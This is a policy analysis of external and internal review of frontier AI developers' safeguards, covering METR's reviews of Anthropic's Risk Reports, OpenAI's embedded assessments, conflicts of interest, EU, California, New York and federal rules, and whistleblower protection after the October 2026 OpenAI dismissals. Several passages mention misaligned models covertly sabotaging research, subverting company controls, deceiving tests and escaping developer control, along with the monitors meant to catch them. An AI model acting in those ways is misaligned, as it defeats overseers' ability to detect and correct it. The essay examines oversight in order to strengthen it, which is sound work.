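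Outsiders can also keep testing safeguards after a launch. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays them to report ways around its safeguards. One of Anthropic's goals is for its internal attackers to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the bounty's participants combined, which suggests that the outsiders were still ahead. Their reports help Anthropic fix a model already in use, but they come too late to inform the decision to release it.

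Outside review of a developer's reasoning is rarer. OpenAI tried a version of this before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate the worst an attacker could do. Over several weeks, outsiders examined the method and results instead of repeating the experiments, which few organisations had the resources to do. OpenAI changed its process in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

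The reviewers judged an estimate of danger, so this wasn't a full review of safeguards. But outsiders can see from OpenAI's record what the reviewers changed.

### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic has unusually detailed rules for outside review of a whole Risk Report. It requires this review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted".

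A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of AI research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Redactions are significant if they keep readers of a report's public version from meaningfully judging whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can each decide that a report meets this description.

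These conditions leave a large gap. If a model could help thousands of people make biological weapons but couldn't automate AI research, Anthropic could redact most of the report and still not need an outside reviewer. The trust can close this gap at its discretion by requesting a review of all or part of any Risk Report.

The rules on who may review are stricter. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers also may not be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Both restrictions on individual reviewers also apply to everyone above them in their own organisation. Anthropic must consult its board on the choice of reviewers and get the trust's approval, so the executives who approve a Risk Report can't choose its reviewers alone.

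Anthropic also wants reviewers with reasons to be candid. It rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. A group that gets 90% of its income from AI developers would still qualify under that wording.

The timetable is the weakest part. The chief executive and the RSO approve the report, then send it to the board and the trust. Anthropic shares it with the outside reviewer within a week and asks for public comments within 30 days of receipt. The comments could arrive 37 days after the board gets the report, when the models may already be on sale. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may later require this. The chief executive and the RSO would still approve the report first unless Anthropic also changed the order of approval.

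The reviewer sees nearly all of the report, since Anthropic may remove only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic may divide the sections among several specialists, in which case no one outside the company has to judge the argument as a whole. Reviewers must not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

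### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's reasoning several times before its October 2026 review. METR (2026) assessed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published its findings on 12 March, five weeks after the model's launch.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that rated the risk from automated research as very low, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support this rating. When METR (2026) published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report and had already prepared an updated review to cover the changes. Outside criticism can evidently improve a company's argument, but this criticism came 73 days after the original report.

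The October review concerned misalignment. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to be able to do serious harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other controls would probably stop most of the harm misaligned models might attempt.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July, but only as METR's best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and to Anthropic's efforts to train the models to behave well.

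That reason weakens as models improve. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had outperformed humans on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so in October. These results don't contradict METR's judgment about Anthropic's models, because succeeding at a set test is much easier than sabotaging a company unnoticed for months. But they suggest that developers can't rely on models' limited abilities for long.

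Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is compatible with believing that the risk is low. Suppose a company's methods produce a "low" rating 90% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when it's high. A reader who was already 80% sure that the risk was low should be only 84% sure after seeing a "low" rating, so most of their confidence would come from what they already believed.

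The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the published report could have come away with too favourable a view of the monitoring, which is probably the best argument for giving outside reviewers the private version.

The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so it could find weak reasoning but was unlikely to discover evidence that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic could also veto publication, which its own policy doesn't allow in a full external review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. METR had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced better access for independent evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

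The terms had already improved by November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data as well as the private report. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by mid-July.

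An outside opinion on that threshold is especially useful because whether external review is required depends partly on Anthropic's own view of how far its models can automate research.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar pledge. OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November.

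Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether anyone could tell if they did. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within the access it has agreed with OpenAI.

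*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, describes a six-week project, starting in early December, on how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this seems a lot like contract work.

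None of the four is responsible for deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. The assessments concentrate on training and internal use, where the Hugging Face breach began. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught that breach, and that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the breach supports the conclusion, since it didn't involve a launch.

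The access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, many records of past runs, and safety case documents. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that these limits disappointed many AI safety researchers. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI hadn't met the pledge, but was glad that it had voluntarily chosen credible partners for valuable work.

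Since 2025, OpenAI has loosened its control over what outsiders publish. In November of that year, it released excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. One required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. Another made their work and the terms of the contract confidential. Read literally, these clauses let OpenAI withhold any finding. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Another excerpt allowed researchers to publish non-commercial work on publicly released models without approval.

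Under the new terms, Transluce has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Both groups can tell readers when the restrictions have affected their conclusions.

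Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and this restriction could matter more. If the same terms had covered the model behind the Hugging Face breach, Transluce could have found the danger beforehand and been unable to tell the public.

The other restriction is that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. The rule protects OpenAI if the engineer is mistaken, but it also lets the company decline to confirm an embarrassing fact that is true, although Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

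The engineer also has to be willing to talk, and engineers may be less willing since October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that one of them linked to communications with METR.

The best feature of the arrangement is that Transluce will give the unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release. Directors will therefore get at least one set of findings without having to ask for it or rely on Altman to pass it on.

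Transluce takes disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI first, and can then escalate them to executives and the same committee. If that isn't enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly.

OpenAI's procedure for conflicts of interest is weaker than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts, whereas Anthropic needs its trust's approval for external reviewers. A company has good reasons to screen out security risks, but it could also use the screening to exclude a persistent critic. Giving the committee the final say would make this less likely.

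OpenAI's protocol for the assessments also provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period is normally a gap between working for an assessor and working for the company it assesses.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already published principles for outside assessors in September, which include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a working jailbreak, which attackers could copy. But a company could launch a model before the public hears about a flaw, so the delay needs a fixed limit, and the board committee should learn of the flaw at once.

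### Money, access and careers

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment in cash, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to review the company favorably, but an assessor who wants another contract still has a reason to please it.

Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI pays for computing and equipment. METR refuses cash from AI developers but accepts free use of their models for research. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this access is worth a great deal of money.

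Grants bring their own difficulties. In late 2024, Apollo Research's *18 Month Update* (2024) reported that the group was still looking for donors who would commit millions of dollars over the long term, and that fundraising took up much of its leaders' time. METR's recent funding, according to Gyges, includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. A donor two steps away is unlikely to influence a particular finding, and Anthropic's conflict rules don't cover such indirect links. But the example shows how hard it is to fund this work with money that has no connection to the industry.

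| | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR's November review of Anthropic | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the reviewers do their own analysis? | Only of the reasoning in Anthropic's internal report | Yes, with extensive internal data | Yes, and they can run some of their own tests |
| Whom do they answer to? | METR | METR | Transluce, though OpenAI must approve each person |
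| Who pays them? | METR, which takes grants and free model use but no cash from developers | METR, on the same basis | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Can they stop a release? | No | No | No, but their full findings go to a committee that can |
| Who controls publication? | Anthropic could veto it | Anthropic could redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions; results on internal-only models stay private |

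Continued access may influence outsiders more than money does. Suppose an evaluator expects to do ten more reviews at Larkfield, and a harsh report adds a 20% chance that the company won't invite it back. By publishing the harsh report, the evaluator would lose two future reviews on average. Even an evaluator that cares only about safety faces this pressure, because those reviews might prevent a disaster. Its staff could sincerely conclude that keeping access justifies softer wording this year.

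Gyges thinks METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because Anthropic could remove it. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's rules bar reviewers from having relatives, partners or housemates at the company, but not close friends.

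METR's record counts against the strongest version of this criticism. In 2026 it found one of Anthropic's arguments inadequately supported and another far from adequate, and it published both findings. But METR agreed in October and November that the risk was low, so neither review shows what it would do if its conclusion threatened a major launch.

Reviewers may also depend on AI developers for future jobs. Developers are obvious employers for people who are good at testing advanced models, and a reviewer who hopes to join a company may avoid embarrassing it. A developer may even want to buy the whole team. OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. Moving in the other direction can also compromise independence, because someone who leaves OpenAI's safeguards team for an evaluator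 may end up reviewing their own work.

A long cooling-off period would reduce both problems, but it would also make the work less attractive in a field already short of people. A narrower rule might be enough. It could bar reviewers from joining a developer they had assessed in the past year, and bar former employees from reviewing systems they had helped build.

### Proposals for greater independence

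Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body could use it to hire reviewers and assign them to companies. Larkfield could not then punish a harsh reviewer by withholding the next contract. The Gujarat trial supports this approach, though its rechecks may explain part of the improvement.

A voluntary fund would still be vulnerable, because a company that supplied half the money could intimidate every reviewer at once by threatening to leave. A legal duty to contribute would remove that threat, as would an endowment large enough to cover several years of work.

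Licensing could make reviewers harder to dismiss. Gyges argues that Anthropic should at least have signed a legal agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers. A licensing body could also set rules on conflicts of interest and ban reviewers who broke them. But recertification didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest, so licensing would do little unless someone also checked the reviewers' work.

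A licensed auditor would also have no settled method to apply. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because nobody has established how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A licence might then give one person's judgment more authority than it deserves. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that many researchers can argue about it and standards can develop.

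This objection is strongest for misalignment. A first licence could cover simpler checks, such as whether a classifier is running, and leave out judgments about the chance of catastrophe.

Defined levels of access would help the public understand how much weight to give a reviewer's approval. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. At the lowest, evaluators can question a model and read its answers but get little other information, which might suit a minor update. The middle level adds limited access to the model's internals and substantial information about it, for a release that is significantly more capable. The highest level gives evaluators full access to the internals, the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues think this level might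 suit a very large jump in capability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

By that last criterion, an outsider with authority to stop a release would need the highest level. Three days of conversations with a model wouldn't be enough, even if the reviewer could see its chain of thought.

Developers object to deeper access mainly because it could expose secrets. An evaluator who studies a classifier closely learns how to get past it, and one who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can let evaluators run analyses without giving them the model's weights, log everything the evaluators do, and keep sensitive documents in secure rooms on site. These precautions, which other industries already use, reduce the risk of a leak but don't eliminate it, so the highest level of access makes sense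 for a few releases a year, not for every update.

Paying reviewers is unlikely to be the main cost. Apollo's team of six for four months amounts to two years of one person's work. Even at $500,000 per person per year, that would come to $1 million, which is very little for a leading developer.

Delaying a release could cost far more. Twenty business days is about 28 calendar days, a quarter of the time between releases if major models come out every 110 days. But outsiders can do much of their work while the company is still running its own tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) avoided the problem by assessing several companies at a set time instead of assessing individual models before launch. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of private information, then approved what METR could disclose.

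The shortage of expertise is harder to solve. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35 and doubts that more than a small fraction of them work directly on evaluations. If 18 of them could do work like Apollo's, they could form three teams of six and, at four months per assessment, complete nine assessments a year. That would be enough for one at each company in the Future of Life Institute's index, but not enough to also review every major release.

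Assigning reviewers at random wouldn't help much if only three or four groups could do the work and most of them had recently worked for the company under review. A common fund could pay to train more people, though they would need several years and real access to models to become good reviewers. Until then, the few experienced reviewers are probably best used to judge the arguments that the most dangerous models have adequate safeguards, while less specialised auditors check that the safeguards are running.

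## Legal duties and job protection for internal reviewers

An AI developer that relies on its own reviewers, or invites a few outsiders in, can usually change the arrangement at any time. Laws in California and the European Union now limit that freedom a little, but they mostly require a developer to explain how it reviews its safeguards rather than to separate the reviewers from the people who want to launch. They also do little to protect a reviewer who expects to lose their job over an unwelcome finding, so it matters who can dismiss reviewers and on what grounds.

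### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides responsibility for these risks into four parts.

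| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking on them | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products |
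| Assurance | Telling the board or a similar body whether the process is adequate | Internal audit or an equivalent, with outside help where appropriate |

This is the three lines model with the board's role stated explicitly. The requirement in the third row comes closer than anything else in current AI rules to separating reviewers from product teams. Under it, the Larkfield executive who monitors L4's safeguards couldn't also be head of product.

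This separation is weaker than it looks, though. A company that follows the whole table can presume that it has met the code's requirement to define responsibilities, but it may meet the requirement another way. The monitoring executive can still report to a chief executive who wants to launch, and the code doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto. The code requires signatories to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable, but it lets them choose who decides that.

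Even so, some companies might not meet the condition. Anthropic's last publicly known Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) was also its chief science officer. If Anthropic counted that person as its monitoring executive, it would not qualify for the presumption, although it may have given the role to somebody else.

The code also requires independent external evaluators to test a model for systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests, with two exceptions. The company can skip external testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. It can also do so if it searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator, provided that it allows for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few qualified groups are available, a developer may often be able to use the second exception honestly. The code doesn't ask external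 evaluators to decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release.

The code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, as the code's chairs explain in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. A developer that doesn't sign must show compliance some other way. By August 2025, the European Commission's (2025) list of signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

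Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing a model itself, and requiring a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

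These powers let the Commission act against a model after its release, but don't make release conditional on its approval. The powers may help internal reviewers mainly because signatories must give the Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks, including how they have allocated these responsibilities. Officials may therefore know which body approves a Gemini model, even though Google's public framework doesn't name it.

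### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, three of which concern the review of safeguards. In the words of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), they are:

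- "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company
- "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes"
- "using third parties to assess" catastrophic risks and how well the mitigations work

The first item is effectively a safeguard adequacy review. But the law requires a developer only to describe its approach to each item, not to separate its reviewers from its product team. Larkfield could comply by writing that its chief executive alone judges the safeguards, on the product team's advice, and that it uses no third parties. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it may report that they were not involved at all.

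Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls this approach disclosure-centered regulation and describes the regime as "foundational but limited".

The law also requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, which makes a voluntary promise of independent review enforceable. If Larkfield writes that nobody who worked on a safeguard will review it, and then lets the classifier team approve its own classifier, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

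But it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer reviewing a draft framework will prefer "an appropriate internal body" to "a committee whose members hold no shares", because a breach of the first is harder to prove. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A $1 million penalty would be small compared with the value of keeping a major launch on schedule.

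The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have banned a large developer from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", so an official or a court could have ruled that a company's safeguards were inadequate, whatever its own reviewers thought. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the basis of amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. The final act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to disclose how they review mitigations, govern themselves and use third parties, and lets them choose the reviewers.

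The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies its requirement for independent third-party audits as the main difference between the bill and the laws in California and New York.

### Federal proposals

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed requiring outside assessment nationwide. In June 2026 they circulated a first draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which had sections on independent audits and on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

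Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" at least every six months and give it timely access to unredacted material. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, licence applicants would have to show technical qualifications and independence from the AI industry, and could lose the licence if they stopped being independent. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, says the verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework, if properly followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk.

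That is an outsider's judgment of adequacy, which neither SB 53 nor the European code requires. But it covers only the framework, and a good framework doesn't guarantee that the safeguards on a particular model work. As with Anthropic's Risk Reports, a model launched just after one assessment could also be in use for months before the next. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

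Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published in October. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes it, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay evaluators only if the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

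Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Factories in Gujarat hired their pollution auditors in a similar market. Banning payment by result wouldn't have helped much there, because a harsh auditor could still lose the client.

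Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The draft requires the court to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public, but doesn't require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale. Hashim does say the draft's provisions on security and on models that escape their developer's control are better than the FRONTIER Act's. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the wording that would override state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

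| | Rule on independence | Outside assessment | Official power to stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European code and AI Act | The monitoring executive shouldn't run research or products | Usually required, for tests of the model | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it | Code voluntary; Act enforceable since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | None; developers describe their governance | Disclosure only | None | In force |
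| RAISE Act | None; developers describe their governance | Disclosure only | None | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Verifiers must be independent of the industry | Every six months for the largest developers | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce | In committee in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators' pay can't depend on results | Periodic | Only through a federal court | Discussion draft, under revision |

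Both federal proposals would override state laws on frontier AI, so passing either could replace SB 53 as well as add to it. Both focus on independence outside the company, and neither would do much to help an internal reviewer whom the chief executive could replace.

### Why the power to dismiss matters

Reviewers aren't independent if the people they review can fire them, even if those people have never threatened anyone. Suppose that each time a Larkfield reviewer objects to a launch, there is a 10% chance that the reviewer eventually loses their job as a result. A strict reviewer who objects four times in a year has a 66% chance of keeping their job, while a lenient one who objects once has a 90% chance. A strict reviewer who recognizes this risk may start to save objections for the worst cases.

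The team becomes more lenient even if no reviewer is intimidated or softens a finding. If Larkfield starts with five strict reviewers and five lenient ones, after three years it can expect to have 1.4 of the strict ones and 3.6 of the lenient ones left, so the strict share of the team falls from half to 28%.

A company has to be able to remove reviewers who are incompetent, obstructive or careless with secrets, but the people whose launches those reviewers judge needn't make that decision. JPMorgan gave its board's risk committee a say in dismissing the chief risk officer. Similarly, under European privacy law, a company's data protection officer reports to the highest level of management, and the company may not dismiss or penalise that officer for doing the job. None of the AI laws or codes above gives a safeguards reviewer equivalent protection.

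### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff on 1 October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently. None of the three is known to have sat on the Safety Advisory Group, but their work was close to that of a safeguards reviewer.

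The dispute apparently began with a leak in September, when a news article described a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that made its reasoning harder for people to read, and the company started looking for the source. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on the private messaging app Signal. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages.

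In a statement quoted by CBS News, OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It hasn't disclosed what the three allegedly shared.

The researchers deny leaking anything, and each said they were given a different reason. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said she was told she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff hadn't acted on her request to remove it. Balesni thinks they were dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires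 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that, according to the researchers' joint letter, Balesni had been careful to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an outside evaluator can share more than the rules allow, and a company can enforce those rules more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Disappearing messages make OpenAI's suspicion easier to understand, since nobody could check afterwards what they had contained, but they would also be a natural precaution for a researcher afraid of being misread.

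The process is easier to judge than the motive. OpenAI's management investigated the three researchers, decided the case and dismissed them, though it had a stake in the outcome of the Hugging Face investigation. Neither side's account, as reported by *Fortune* and the Associated Press, mentions the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewing the decision beforehand. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote to that committee and to the Safety Advisory Group a week after their dismissal. If the committee had privately reviewed the evidence before the dismissals, OpenAI could have protected its secrets and still had an answer to the charge of retaliation.

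In their letter, the three described former colleagues as "afraid to speak" and warned that abrupt dismissals were chilling OpenAI's open culture. They have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of the staff. But the effect is plausible whatever the real reason for the dismissals was. Employees who see the METR contact escorted out, and hear no specific explanation, can't tell which conversations are safe, so they will probably have fewer of them.

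The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the episode to end its work with METR or to cut evaluators' access. OpenAI didn't end the work, and in November it named METR as one of the embedded assessors.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and sent OpenAI eleven sets of questions to answer by 13 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, their letter also cites a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The letter notes that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings when it answered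 Casar's earlier questions in August.

If the report is accurate, someone had correctly judged which tests were risky but was overruled by people with a release schedule, so the breach wasn't only a misjudgment about risk.

### Reporting channels at Anthropic and OpenAI

Reviewers who think the company is breaking its own rules need to be able to report it to someone who isn't responsible for the breach. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff report suspected breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), anonymously if they wish. The company has promised to investigate these reports and protect the people who make them from retaliation. Reports about the RSO's own conduct go to one or more board members. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising a company, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns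 publicly.

The reporting route that bypasses the RSO is valuable because the RSO interprets the policy and approves the reports written under it. The 2025 version of the policy had no matching exception for complaints about the chief executive. A complaint that the chief executive had pushed through a weak Risk Report would have gone to the RSO, who had also approved that report.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI refers employees who suspect a breach to its Raising Concerns Policy and promises to investigate and correct what it finds. The company also has an anonymous "integrity hotline", which it cited in 2024 when current and former staff complained that they couldn't speak freely (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). A hotline can protect someone who reports a missing approval, but it is less useful to a specialist whose objection only a few people in the company could have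 written.

Both companies' channels are for reporting breaches of policy, but a safeguards reviewer's most serious disagreement may not involve a breach. If Larkfield's committee follows every step and approves L4, nobody has broken a rule, even if one member is convinced that the 95% target is far too low. Anthropic's policy sets no maximum risk, so a decision there to accept too much risk is also hard to describe as noncompliance.

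### What whistleblower law covers

SB 53 offers the most specific legal protection. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include most safeguards reviewers. A developer may not retaliate against these employees, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that they are disclosing a danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

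Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. This partly closes the gap at Anthropic, since a complaint about the chief executive would reach the other directors.

The rules on evidence favour the employee. If a dismissed reviewer shows that a protected report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A company that gives its reasons only verbally, as Korbak says OpenAI did, would find this harder to prove.

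The thresholds are high, though. A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The danger must also be "specific and substantial". By the reasoning behind Larkfield's 1% limit, a reviewer who sees a 5% chance that L4's safeguards are inadequate should not approve them. But a court might not see a specific and substantial danger when the safeguards are 95% likely to be adequate. Most of a reviewer's useful work consists of raising ordinary doubts like this one, which the law protects less well than warnings of clear danger.

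The definition also excludes contractors, so Larkfield's hired attackers would have to rely on other laws. New York's general labour law does cover independent contractors, and it applies to any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, without a minimum number of victims. The EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it mainly helps those who work in the EU, and most of the leading developers' reviewers are in the United States.

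The most important gap after October is the lack of clear protection for reviewers who talk to outside evaluators. California protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with the authority to investigate, but does not list outside evaluators. The European code treats non-retaliation as one sign of a healthy risk culture, but only for staff who inform the authorities. If Korbak was dismissed for what he told METR, neither rule clearly covers him, even though OpenAI had appointed METR and made him METR's contact.

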